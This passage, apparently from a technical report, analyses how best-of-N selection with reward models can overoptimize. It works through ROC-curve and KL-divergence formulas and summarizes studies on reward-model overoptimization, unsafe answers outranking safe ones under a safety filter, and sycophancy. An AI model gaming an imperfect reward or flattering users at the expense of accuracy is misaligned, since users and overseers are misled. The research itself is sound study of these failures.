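Here ψ(F) is the probability that a random answer scores below the threshold, which equals the score rank u of an answer at the threshold. The formula is therefore the same integral as before, but it indexes the incorrect answers by F instead of by rank.

For large N, only the start of the curve matters. If T is already above zero at F = 0, some correct answers outscore every incorrect one, and accuracy approaches 100%. Otherwise, if the curve is smooth near the origin and has slope s there, accuracy approaches

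(1 − p)s / ((1 − p)s + p)

In the earlier example where a few harmful answers completely fool the reward model, p was 1%, and the top thousandth of the ranking contained 4% of the harmful answers but only about 0.06% of the harmless ones. The slope at the origin is therefore about 0.015, and the formula gives a limit of 60% harmless and 40% harmful, as before. The curve starts out almost flat, which can't be inferred from the area under it, 0.72.

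A curve is concave if its slope never increases from left to right. Moving right along an ROC curve means moving to lower scores, so concavity means that the chance of an incorrect answer never rises with score. Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy then never falls as N grows. Overoptimization of a yes-or-no outcome therefore requires a section of the ROC curve that isn't concave. As with turning points in h, such a section doesn't always show up in the best-of-N results.

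### A match that algebra guarantees

To test the formula, Dorner and colleagues took a few GSM8K questions that a small Qwen3 model had answered incorrectly and sampled 1,000 answers to each. Both the models that wrote the answers and the verifiers came from the Qwen3 and Llama families. A verifier reasoned through each answer step by step, then rated the answer's chance of being correct from 0 to 10. In some runs, the score was the average of five such ratings.

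The researchers computed each verifier's ROC curve from the 1,000 answers and put it into the formula. They then simulated best-of-N by repeatedly drawing N answers from the same 1,000. The formula's predictions closely matched the simulations on every question shown in the paper. On one question, with a small Llama model as the generator and two Llama models as verifiers, the error stayed below one percentage point.

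The formula and the simulation compute the same average over the same answers, so they had to agree up to random variation in the simulation. Their agreement is still a useful check on the algebra and the code. It also confirms that the formula works for coarse scores with many ties, although the main proof assumes that scores are continuous or have been smoothed. Dorner and colleagues show that adding a tiny random number to each score breaks the ties without changing best-of-N accuracy and replaces the steps in the ROC curve with straight lines.

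Predicting the results for 1,000 fresh answers would be much harder. At N = 64, nearly half of the winners come from the top 1% of the ranking, which is ten answers out of 1,000. If half of the top-ranked answers to a question are correct, the accuracy estimated from one set of 1,000 has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Rare harms would be even harder to predict. With p = 1%, the set would contain about ten harmful answers, and the slope at the origin would depend on where the one or two highest-scoring ones ranked.

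Dorner and colleagues also ran best-of-N on the whole GSM8K test set and on MATH500, a set of 500 harder mathematics problems, but did not compute the formula's predictions for these runs. Across GSM8K as a whole, verifiers diverged at larger N, as they had on a single question in the earlier experiment. A Qwen3 verifier with 4 billion parameters matched one with 32 billion at small N and then fell behind.

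### What 162 simulations add to the theorems

In October 2026, Gui and colleagues published simulations of 162 combinations of three distributions of true quality, nine kinds of error and six correlations between score and quality. For each combination they generated 20,000 pools of 512 answers. They counted a decline only if quality was lower at N = 512 than at the best N and the difference was statistically significant at the 95% level.

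| Distribution of true quality | Declined by N = 512 | Highest at N = 512 | Level or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over a fixed range | 24 | 20 | 10 |
| Half correct, half incorrect | 28 | 7 | 19 |
| Normal, with no upper limit | 17 | 31 | 6 |

The outcomes matched the previous section's division into light and heavy tails. Normal errors caused no declines under any of the three quality distributions, and Student-t errors with 2.5 degrees of freedom caused declines most reliably. Fewer declines occurred when quality had no upper limit, because the highest scores could then come from exceptionally good answers as well as from exceptionally large errors.

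Most of these simulations satisfy the assumptions of the theorems, so their eventual outcomes could not have contradicted the theory unless a proof was wrong. The theorems do not determine whether a decline begins at an N that anyone would use. For Student-t errors, Gui and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that could have failed. The logarithm of the error density is concave out to √ν times the error's scale, where ν is the number of degrees of freedom, and convex beyond that. Expected quality therefore starts to fall at about that distance, and the best N should be roughly

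1 / P(error exceeds √ν times its scale)

The rule gives 4, 11 and 26 for one, three and five degrees of freedom. When half of all answers are correct, exact calculation gives 5, 11 and 22 to 24.

The rule assumes that the gap between good and bad answers is small compared with √ν times the error's scale, so it is less accurate for better reward models, whose errors are smaller. It also gives the same N for every correlation between score and quality, but the best N in the simulations rose with the correlation.

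### One clear decline in mathematics

For a test on real answers, Gui and colleagues had the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each problem in MATH-500 and to each of the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K. Four open reward models, three from the Skywork series and one from the Tulu 3 project, each scored every answer twice, once with the question and once without it. This gave 16 best-of-N curves across the two datasets.

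When the reward models received both question and answer, as their designers intended, none of the eight curves had a statistically supported decline up to N = 256. When they received only the answer, one of the eight did. On MATH-500, accuracy under the Tulu reward model peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 6.0 percentage points at N = 256.

The missing question is a plausible cause, since a reward model can hardly judge an answer without knowing what it answers. To check this, Gui and colleagues had the Tulu model score the same answers twice more, once with the placeholder "[Question omitted]" in place of the question and once with the question from a different problem.

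| Input to the Tulu reward model | Pairs ordered correctly | Accuracy of the top 1% relative to average | Best N | Loss from best N to N = 256 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | +5.4 points | 64 | 0.5 points (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Answer only | 58% | −3.1 points | 4 | 6.0 points (3.2 to 8.8) |
| Placeholder and answer | 70% | +4.9 points | 96 | 0.8 points (−0.7 to 2.3) |
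| Wrong question and answer | 61% | +2.3 points | 16 | 1.0 points (−1.4 to 3.4) |

The clear decline disappeared with the placeholder, even though the reward model had no more information about the question than in the answer-only condition. The placeholder also kept the usual format of an exchange between user and assistant, whereas the answer-only condition put the answer alone where the user's message would normally go. Gui and colleagues conclude that the missing question alone can't explain the decline and that the change of format may have contributed.

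The format change did not always cause a decline either. In the same format, the other three reward models showed no clear decline on MATH-500, and Tulu showed none on GSM8K. A preference for long answers, a common fault in reward models, doesn't explain the decline, because the top-scoring answers in the failing condition were shorter than the rest. They also contained fewer equations and were less likely to mark a final answer.

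The table also contains one match that was guaranteed. At N = 256, best-of-N draws the whole pool, so its accuracy is how often the highest-scoring answer is correct. A sharp enough drop in accuracy at the top of the ranking must therefore appear as a loss at large N. The experiment is mainly useful as evidence of how often such drops occur with ordinary reward models, and they occurred only when the input was abnormal.

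### Thirteen reward models on five tasks

A broader test used PPE, a public reward-model benchmark that has 32 answers to each prompt. Llama 3 8B, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini wrote the answers. The five tasks cover mathematics, science, general academic knowledge, Python programming and following instructions. Gui and colleagues analyzed the scores of 13 reward models on each task, or 65 pairs of model and task. They compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers with that of all 32.

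In six of the 65 pairings, this top eighth was less accurate than average. All six involved MBPP+, the set of short Python programming problems.

| Reward model | Pairs ordered correctly | Accuracy of the top eighth relative to average | Best N | Loss from best N to N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 54% | −1.4 points | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51% | −2.8 points | 2 | 4.3 points |
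| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | −3.9 points | 1 | 4.5 points |
| Nemotron 340B | 48% | −6.8 points | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Starling 7B | 39% | −15.7 points | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2 7B | 45% | −11.4 points | 1 | 17.1 points |

These failures are serious, but a simple count of correctly ordered pairs would have revealed most of them, so they are not the hidden kind that the theory describes. The InternLM2, Nemotron and Starling models ordered fewer than half of the pairs correctly, so even a second draw made the result worse. Eurus and Skywork Llama improved accuracy at N = 2 before reducing it. Only the Eurus decline met Gui and colleagues' statistical standard for a rise followed by a fall, and Eurus ranked answers barely better than chance on average. The benchmark therefore contains no clear case of a reward model that ranks answers well on average but gives its highest scores to bad ones.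 However, with only 32 answers per prompt, it can't reveal a problem confined to the top thousandth.

The highest-scoring incorrect programs looked more polished than other incorrect programs. They were about 13% longer and typically had three more lines. They were also more likely to be valid Python, to define the requested function and to describe what it did. These features may have raised their reward scores, but Gui and colleagues did not test this.

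To check their method, they also applied it to a deliberately crude rule that scores answers by verbosity. The answers this rule scored in the top eighth were less accurate than average on all five tasks. This shows that the method can detect this kind of failure outside programming, so the failure's absence among the 13 trained reward models is more informative.

The results also depended on which language model wrote the programs. The programs in Eurus's top eighth were correct 13.0 percentage points more often than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but 12.7 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did. The losses by N = 32 were 1.1 points for Llama 3 8B and 17.8 points for Claude 3 Haiku. For the other five reward models too, the top eighth was better than average for some language models and worse for others. A value of N that is safe for a reward model with one language model may therefore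 be unsafe with another.

Gui and colleagues tested a forecast on separate prompts, unlike the comparisons that used a single set of answers. They divided the prompts into two halves, used one half to choose a maximum N wherever the top eighth was worse than average, and measured the result on the other half. For Eurus, Nemotron, Starling and InternLM2 7B, the chosen maximum avoided the whole loss in the table. These gains remained significant after correction for multiple tests, but those for Skywork Llama and InternLM2 1.8B did not. The four supported losses were therefore not due to chance in the choice of prompts, although the test did not cover larger N.

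### Ten thousand answers per problem

Yano and colleagues, also writing in October 2026, could examine much larger values of N because they used a public dataset with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. The problems came from MATH, GSM8K, MiniF2F (formal proofs) and CodeContests (competitive programming). Six reward models scored the answers, and the researchers simulated best-of-N 1,000 times at each N.

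They report average scores from the six reward models for three combinations of a problem set and a language model, giving 18 cases. Correct answers had the higher average score in all 18, and incorrect answers had the larger variance in 16. For GSM8K answers by Llama 3 8B, for example, the smallest Skywork model gave correct answers an average score of 4.2 (standard deviation 1.4) and incorrect answers an average of 1.1 (standard deviation 2.3).

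Under the normal model described earlier, these means and spreads determine how accuracy changes with N. Yano and colleagues counted how often each combination of means and spreads occurred across individual problems:

| Higher average score | Larger spread | Predicted accuracy as N grows | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Rises, then falls toward 0 | 70.8% |
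| Correct answers | Correct answers | Rises toward 100% | 18.1% |
| Incorrect answers | Incorrect answers | Falls toward 0 | 9.7% |
| Incorrect answers | Correct answers | Falls, then rises toward 100% | 1.4% |

The normal model therefore predicts that accuracy will eventually approach zero in about 80% of cases, which would lower the average to about 20%. But for the four reward models whose overall results Yano and colleagues tabulate, measured average accuracy rose with every doubling of N from 32 to 8,192. It rose by 3 to 6 percentage points in total, reaching between 34% and 39%.

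One reason is that a predicted decline may not begin until N is very large. Applying the crossover formula to the published averages gives only a rough idea of scale, because each problem has its own means and spreads. For MATH answers by Llama 3 8B, the formula predicts that the highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct one at about N = 4 under the reward model RAMO, but only at about N = 25,000 under the 8-billion-parameter Skywork Qwen3 model. For GSM8K answers under the smallest Skywork model, the predicted crossover is at about N = 280. The low figure for RAMO is consistent with the finding that declines were particularly common under that model.

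The assumption of normal scores is also doubtful. Under most of the reward models, a statistical test rejected normality for the scores of incorrect MATH answers by the language model Pythia 12B on more than three-quarters of problems. On GSM8K, the scores of incorrect answers were skewed toward low values under all six reward models. Some of their extra spread therefore came from very low scores, which best-of-N almost never selects, so a large variance among incorrect answers is a warning only if it comes from unusually high scores.

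Average accuracy can rise while accuracy falls on many individual problems. Yano and colleagues do not report how many problems had a decline; the 70.8% is the share that met a condition for an eventual decline. They do report average accuracy for the cases that declined. Under the smallest Skywork model, it was 15.8% at N = 32, peaked at 16.3% at N = 256 and fell to 3.7% at N = 8,192. These cases were selected because they declined, so the figures show how severe a decline can be but not how common declines are.

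Yano and colleagues also tested the crossover formula's predictions by using it to decide when to stop sampling. Without using correctness labels, their procedure fits two normal distributions to the scores, assumes that the one with the higher mean represents correct answers, and stops at the estimated crossover if the other has the larger spread. Where accuracy declined, with up to 8,192 draws allowed, this recovered 26% to 44% of the accuracy lost since the peak, depending on the reward model. Part of the remaining loss may come from fitting the wrong distributions, but even stopping at the exact crossover would be too late, because accuracy starts to fall before the highest scores of the two groups become equal.

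## Do the reward-overoptimization results fit this account?

In 2022, researchers at OpenAI measured how best-of-N affects gold reward, the score from a separate and usually larger reward model used as the ground truth. Gold reward typically rises with N at first, then falls in some experiments but not in others. A Gaussian copula between proxy score and gold reward roughly predicts the rise, but the fall requires a utility curve that turns downward near the top of the ranking. None of these experiments measured harm, so Q(u) here means the average gold reward at score rank u.

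### How far selection moves the answers

Most of these experiments plot gold reward against KL divergence rather than N. KL divergence, mentioned earlier, measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For each answer that best-of-N returns, we divide the probability that best-of-N returns it by the probability that the model writes it in a single draw, then take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, and it is zero if selection leaves the distribution unchanged.

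At score rank u, the ratio of the two probabilities is N u^(N−1), the weight from the best-of-N integral. Its logarithm is ln N + (N − 1) ln u, and the average of ln u at the winning rank is −1/N, which leads to the formula quoted earlier:

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

It equals 0.6 at N = 4 and 10 at N = 60,000.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence, because a real model has a finite number of possible answers. Researchers had long treated it as exact. In the paper's example, a model has two equally likely answers. Best-of-N can at most return the better one every time, which doubles its probability, so the true KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as N increases. For the parent's question with ten equally likely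 answers, the true value can't exceed ln 10, or 2.3, and the formula gives a larger value from N = 27 onward.

The formula's error is at most 2N(N − 1) times the probability of the model's most likely answer. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the error is less than 0.01 at N = 64. The formula is therefore nearly exact for long answers, which the model almost never repeats word for word, but it can be far off for short ones.

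The formula depends on N but not on the reward model. KL divergence measures how much the distribution changed, regardless of whether the change favored harmful answers. In the earlier comparison of copulas with a correlation of −0.5, best-of-64 had a KL divergence of 3.2 under both reward models, but 0.004% of selected answers were harmful under one and 1.2% under the other.

It does impose a ceiling on harm. Grouping the answers into harmful and harmless can't increase the KL divergence, so

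P_N ln(P_N/p) + (1 − P_N) ln((1 − P_N)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL

With p = 1% and a KL divergence of 3.2, this allows a harm rate of up to 80%. Counting draws gave a lower ceiling of 47% at the same N, so a developer who knows N learns nothing more about harm from the KL divergence.

### The experiment that established the pattern

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a gold reward model because collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive. They used this 6-billion-parameter model to score pairs of answers to the same prompt, and always labeled the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They set aside 10% of 100,000 such comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models on the rest. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the language model that wrote the answers had 1.2 billion.

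As N grew, average gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence and gold reward set to zero at N = 1, Gao and colleagues found that the curves followed

gold reward = d(α − βd)

The coefficient α is the initial slope, and β determines how strongly the curve bends downward. Gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold reward, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

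They chose this form for the law after seeing results only up to N = 1,000. They then ran best-of-N up to N = 60,000, and the law predicted the new results well. This tested the law on new data, unlike the comparisons in the previous section, which used the same answers for the formula and the simulation.

Both coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, and β was smaller for larger proxies. More training data also gave higher gold reward and less overoptimization, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Replacing the language model with a 6-billion-parameter one reduced the gain from selection but hardly moved the peak in gold reward.

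Gold reward isn't the same as quality. One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 returned the correct answer, "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, with a gold reward of −0.34, which looks like a clear case of overoptimization. But best-of-30,000 returned a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the correct answer.

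Average gold reward is also a poor way to detect rare harm. Suppose selection raises the harm rate from 0.1% to 1%, and each additional harmful answer has a gold reward 4.5 standard deviations below that of the answer it replaces. These answers lower the average by only 0.04 standard deviations, which gains on the other 99% of answers could easily offset.

### The utility curve behind the law

Gao and colleagues fitted their law to data rather than deriving it from a utility curve. Using the best-of-N integral, we can work backward from the law to a curve that would produce it. The derivation below is approximate and does not come from their paper.

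To examine the α term, suppose gold reward has a standard normal distribution and is linked to the proxy by a Gaussian copula with correlation ρ. Let z be the proxy's normal score, which is the standard normal quantile at rank u, so an answer at the 97.7th percentile has z = 2. The average gold reward at z is then ρz, so best-of-N returns an answer with an average gold reward of ρ times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws.

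For very large N, that maximum grows like √(2 ln N), while d grows like √(ln N), so their ratio tends to √2, or 1.41. At practical N the ratio is slightly lower. According to the expansion that Yano and colleagues use, the maximum falls short of √(2 ln N) by about

(ln ln N + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln N))

which is 0.6 at N = 1,000. The formula for d has a correction of its own, and the two nearly cancel. The ratio of the expected maximum to d is 1.28 at N = 2, 1.33 at N = 1,000 and 1.35 at N = 60,000. Gold reward under a Gaussian copula is therefore almost a straight line when plotted against d, with α ≈ 1.3ρ and β = 0.

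The β term is proportional to d², which is ln N − 1 + 1/N. To reproduce it, we need a quantity whose average at the winning rank grows like ln N. One such quantity is −ln(1 − u). Because ranks are uniform before selection, −ln(1 − u) has an exponential distribution with mean 1, like the waiting time for a random event. The winner has the longest of N waiting times. On average, the first of N events happens after 1/N, the next after a further 1/(N − 1), and so on until the last, which takes a further 1. The expected longest wait is therefore the Nth harmonic number,

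1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N ≈ ln N + 0.577

A utility curve that contains −β(−ln(1 − u) − 1) thus reproduces the β term to within 0.577β at every N. Replacing −ln(1 − u) − 1 with −ln(−ln u) − ln u − 1.577 makes the match exact. Near the top of the ranking, which is the part that matters, both versions fall at the same rate.

Far up the ranking, the fraction of a normal distribution above z shrinks roughly like e^(−z²/2), so −ln(1 − u) is roughly z²/2. Leaving out constants, the whole utility curve is approximately

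Q ≈ (α/1.3) z − (β/2) z²

Gold reward has one term that rises in proportion to the normal-scored proxy, z, and another that falls with z². At realistic ranks, z²/2 only roughly approximates −ln(1 − u). At z = 3, for example, z²/2 is 4.5 and −ln(1 − u) is 6.6, so calculations should use the logarithm.

Take α = 1 and β = 0.25 as an illustration:

| N | d | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
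| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In the corresponding utility curve, average gold reward rises with score up to a rank of about 0.997 and falls above it. The entire decline in the table comes from the top 0.3% of the ranking.

The derivation assumes that gold reward is normally distributed within each prompt, which may not hold. It also describes an average over prompts, so gold reward may start to fall at a much lower rank on some prompts and never fall on others. Experiments that stop at N = 60,000 provide little evidence about ranks much closer to the top than 1 − 1/60,000. Under the law, gold reward falls without limit as N grows, which can't be true of any outcome with a minimum, such as the share of harmless answers.

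The downward turn doesn't depend on these approximations. Gui and colleagues proved that a best-of-N curve has no more turning points than the underlying utility curve. Since average gold reward rose and then fell, the average utility curve must turn at least once.

### Why Gaussian noise can't explain the fall

Suppose the proxy score equals gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise. Gao and colleagues show that if gold reward is also normally distributed, the expected gold reward of an answer with proxy score s is

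average gold reward + (s − average score) × V_gold / (V_gold + V_noise)

where V_gold and V_noise are the variances of the gold reward and the noise. If these are equal, half of any gain in proxy score is real, at every N. The fraction can shrink if the noise grows, but it can't become negative, so gold reward always rises with the proxy score. In copula terms, gold reward and proxy score are jointly normal with a positive correlation, which yields the α term and nothing else.

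Gao and colleagues call this loss to noise regressional Goodhart, but they attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to another effect, extremal Goodhart. Stronger selection favors answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, and patterns the proxy learned from ordinary answers stop holding. For example, longer answers might be better within the training data but stop being better past some length. This explanation is plausible because the answers that win at N = 60,000 are so rare that few like them would appear among 90,000 comparisons. But the shape of the curve isn't enough to confirm it, because independent heavy-tailed errors can also make gold reward rise and then fall.

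If average gold reward fell below its value at N = 1, that would rule out independent errors of every kind, because they can't push it that low, for the same reason that they can't push the harm rate above p. Under the law of Gao and colleagues, gold reward does eventually fall below its starting value, once d exceeds α/β, but with α = 1 and β = 0.25 this happens at about N = 24 million. A fall from a peak is compatible with independent errors as long as gold reward stays at or above its starting value.

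### Small proxies and noisy labels

Khalaf and colleagues, whose theorem about turning points failed earlier in this report, also ran an experiment that produced such a fall. They used an existing collection of 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, written by a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. The gold model was AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. The proxies had only 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 pairs of answers that the gold model had ranked. In half of the training sets, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between human raters. They trained each proxy with four random seeds and applied it to 800 of the prompts.

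Some proxies reproduced the familiar rise and fall in gold reward. The pattern appeared even with clean labels, but it was more pronounced with noisy ones and more visible when the proxy had less training data. Under other proxies, gold reward fell from the first extra draws. Unless these declines were due to chance, those proxies' errors can't have been independent of gold reward.

Random label noise doesn't imply errors of this kind. When a quarter of the labels are reversed, the answer with the higher gold reward is still labeled as better three-quarters of the time, so a proxy with unlimited data could learn the right order. With limited data, however, noise makes the proxy more likely to learn patterns that don't hold.

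Khalaf and colleagues suggest that the errors of a proxy trained on more data may appear at smaller N, which would explain the immediate declines. That would be surprising, since Gao and colleagues found that more data led to higher gold reward. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

In a third pattern, which appeared with noisy labels and 20,000 or 80,000 pairs, gold reward fell or stayed level at small and medium N and then rose suddenly at large N. A utility curve that falls and then rises near the top would produce a decline followed by a recovery. But when N is close to the number of answers in the pool, the result depends on the few highest-scoring answers to each prompt, so a sudden late rise is weaker evidence than an early decline.

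### What more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they find that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly like

√min(ln M, K)

The theory treats the gold rewards of all possible answers as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. With unlimited data, a method that stays within KL divergence K can gain at most σ√(2K), which is the same square-root growth as the α term. With limited data, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and only some fraction s of those suit any given prompt. Because the comparisons give no information about other answers, the best possible result is to pick the highest of about 2sM normal draws, for a gain of about σ√(2 ln(2sM)),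 however large K is.

To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any N. For the smallest proxy, four possible curves explained the following shares of the variation in these peaks:

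| Growth of peak gold reward | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 99.2% |
| ln M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

This is good evidence that the benefit grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, but weaker evidence that it grows as √(ln M). Between M = 600 and M = 300,000, √(ln M) rises from 2.5 to 3.6, and over that range it is almost a straight line in ln M. The fits also include a free constant, which the theory doesn't have. With noisy labels, ln M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(ln M) did. With clean labels, statistical tests favored √(ln M) for the two larger proxies.

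The experiment also doesn't show where K becomes smaller than ln M. At N = 8,192, K is 8.0, which ln M exceeds once M is above about 3,000. Taken literally, the short formula implies that more data should stop helping there, but the peaks kept following √(ln M) up to M = 300,000. This doesn't contradict the full theorem, because its upper limit depends on ln(sM) and the gain it guarantees depends on ln(s√M), where s is unknown.

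The law describes only peaks, so it doesn't predict what happens to gold reward at larger N. The theory assumes an ideal proxy whose score is the expected gold reward given all the comparisons. A higher score from that proxy means higher gold reward on average, so its utility curve never turns downward, and gold reward levels off once the data are exhausted. Gold reward falls only if a trained proxy ranks some answers above others that are better on average.

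### When gold reward levels off and when it falls

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found no fall in gold reward up to N = 256. Their language models and proxies had between 1 and 2 billion parameters, and their gold reward was the average of two 8-billion-parameter models. *APLOT* (2025), a paper on training more robust reward models, used larger proxies, with 8 billion parameters, and a gold model with 27 billion. It reports that gold reward under several proxies leveled off or fell once the KL divergence passed 2, which corresponds to N of about 19.

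| Experiment | Proxy size (parameters) | Training comparisons | Gold reward as N grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 3 million to 3 billion | 90,000 in the size comparison | Rose, then fell, with N up to 60,000 |
| Khalaf and colleagues | 44 million | 10,000 to 80,000 | Rose and fell, fell at once, or recovered late |
| *APLOT* | 8 billion | 40,000 | Leveled off or fell beyond N ≈ 19 under several proxies |
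| Wang and colleagues | 1 to 2 billion | 5,000 to 80,000 | No fall up to N = 256 |

Proxy quality explains part of the difference. Very small proxies with noisy labels produced the worst results, and Gao and colleagues found that β shrinks as proxies grow, which moves the peak to larger N. But size alone doesn't prevent overoptimization, since it appeared from N ≈ 19 with the largest proxies in the table but not up to N = 256 with Wang and colleagues' smaller ones. A likely reason is that *APLOT* tested the largest proxies on prompts deliberately unlike those in their training data.

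Even without overoptimization, part of the gain in proxy score can have no matching gain in gold reward. Wang and colleagues measured this share after standardizing both scores. At N = 64, it was 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000. A Gaussian copula predicts a share of 1 − ρ at every N. For two proxies whose correlation with gold reward was 0.71, it predicts 29%. At a KL divergence of 4, the measured shares for these proxies ranged from 24% to 37% across two language models. The agreement is only approximate, partly because Wang and colleagues standardized scores over many prompts together, but it suggests that the α term alone describes their best-of-N results fairly well.

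Reinforcement learning moved the same language models much further, to KL divergences above 100, where gold reward leveled off while the proxy score kept rising. Wang and colleagues attribute this plateau to the penalty on KL divergence, which limits how far training can go. When they loosened the penalty in an exploratory run, gold reward fell by 0.07 standard deviations from its peak.

Whether a best-of-N experiment finds a fall in gold reward can depend on the range of N it covers. At N = 256, d is only 2.1, so the results of Wang and colleagues are compatible with a peak just beyond that point. The curve is also very flat near its peak. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, gold reward stays within 0.06 of its peak from N = 25 to N = 1,400. An experiment that covered only this range could easily report a plateau, even though gold reward would fall a third below its peak by N = 60,000.

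## What has been measured about harm itself?

Correctness and gold reward are only proxies for harm. A few studies have measured harmful or sycophantic answers under best-of-N. Across these studies, selection made some kinds of bad answer rarer and others more common. None of them reports how often harm occurs at each score rank, so h(u) has to be inferred from how the results change with N.

### Harmful answers to provocative questions

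*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) came closest to measuring P_N. In its experiment, the 1-billion-parameter language model Olmo-2 answered prompts from AttaQ, a collection of questions meant to provoke harmful answers. One of two reward models chose among the answers, and GPT-4o rated the chosen answer from 0 (clearly harmful) to 2 (safe).

With the weaker reward model, the 7-billion-parameter Beaver, ratings got worse at large N, so average harmlessness must fall as score rises somewhere in the ranking, probably near the top. Aminian and colleagues report no such decline with the 8-billion-parameter ArmoRM.

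Aminian and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the reward models, but what each model was trained to score may matter as much. Beaver comes from the Safe RLHF project of Dai and colleagues (2023), which trained one model to score helpfulness and a separate "cost" model to score harm. If Aminian and colleagues used the helpfulness model, as their description suggests, its score was not meant to penalize harm.

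The ratings are also less precise than a harm rate. A lower average could mean a few more dangerous answers or many more mildly objectionable ones. The instructions to GPT-4o define the scores 0, 1 and 2 but then mistakenly ask for "1, 2, or 3". GPT-4o may have usually ignored the mistake, but some ratings could be wrong.

Harm can also rise with N when a safety filter screens the candidates. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* reports language-model experiments in which the system returned unsafe answers more often as N grew, mainly because unsafe answers that had passed the filter became more likely to outrank every safe candidate. If score were unrelated to harm, this would become less likely as N grew, because there would be more safe candidates to outrank. Among the answers that passed the filter, harm must therefore have risen with score over some part of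 the ranking.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to please users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy, is only a partial stand-in for harm. Agreeing with a user that all rocks are solid does little damage, but agreeing that face masks don't prevent COVID transmission could do a lot.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Its training data combined human judgments of helpfulness with an AI's judgments of harmlessness. For each prompt, a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful wrote 32 answers, and the researchers varied N from 1 to 32. They measured three behaviors:

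- **Answer sycophancy:** changing a factual answer to suit a belief that the user has mentioned.
- **Mimicry sycophancy:** repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.
- **Feedback sycophancy:** judging an argument more favorably when the user likes it.

In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) found that feedback sycophancy rose as N grew, while answer and mimicry sycophancy fell. They found a similar rise in feedback sycophancy with a different reward model.

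In an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, the language model OpenChat-3.5 commented on each of 300 poems three times: once with no opinion from the user, once after the user said they really liked the poem, and once after the user said they really disliked it. In each case, the reward model UltraRM, trained on human and synthetic preferences, picked the best of up to 32 comments. GPT-4 then judged how often a stated opinion made the comment more positive than the one given without an opinion. The gap between liked and disliked poems widened as N grew, but narrowed instead when they subtracted a penalty for sycophancy from the reward score. The language model and the poems were the same in both cases, so the widening came from the reward scores.

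Strictly speaking, this measure has no harm curve, because it compares answers to different prompts and no comment is sycophantic on its own. But it shows that UltraRM's preference for positive or negative comments depended on what the user had said about the poem.

Sharma and colleagues also ran a test with N = 4,096, where 98% of winners come from the top thousandth of the ranking. They collected 266 common misconceptions, sorted them into eight difficulty levels, and told the helpful-only model to argue for each one persuasively. Claude 2 judged whether the selected answer refuted the misconception.

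Selection made refutations more common overall, but at the hardest level, about 75% of misconceptions still received a sycophantic answer at N = 4,096. An ideal selector that always chose a refutation if there was one would have reduced this to about 25%. A refutation was therefore available for about 75% of these misconceptions, and the Claude 2 reward model did not select one in two-thirds of those cases.

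The 75% figure is rough, since the hardest level contains only 33 misconceptions and the standard error is about 8 percentage points. The base rate is also artificial, because a model told to deceive will refute a misconception only by accident. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often an ordinary assistant would return a sycophantic answer.

Human raters had trouble with the same misconceptions. Sharma and colleagues asked five crowd workers to compare each persuasive falsehood with a detailed correction and not to look anything up. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. More ratings of this kind would not necessarily teach a reward model to recognize the most convincing falsehoods.

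### Prompts on which selection makes things worse

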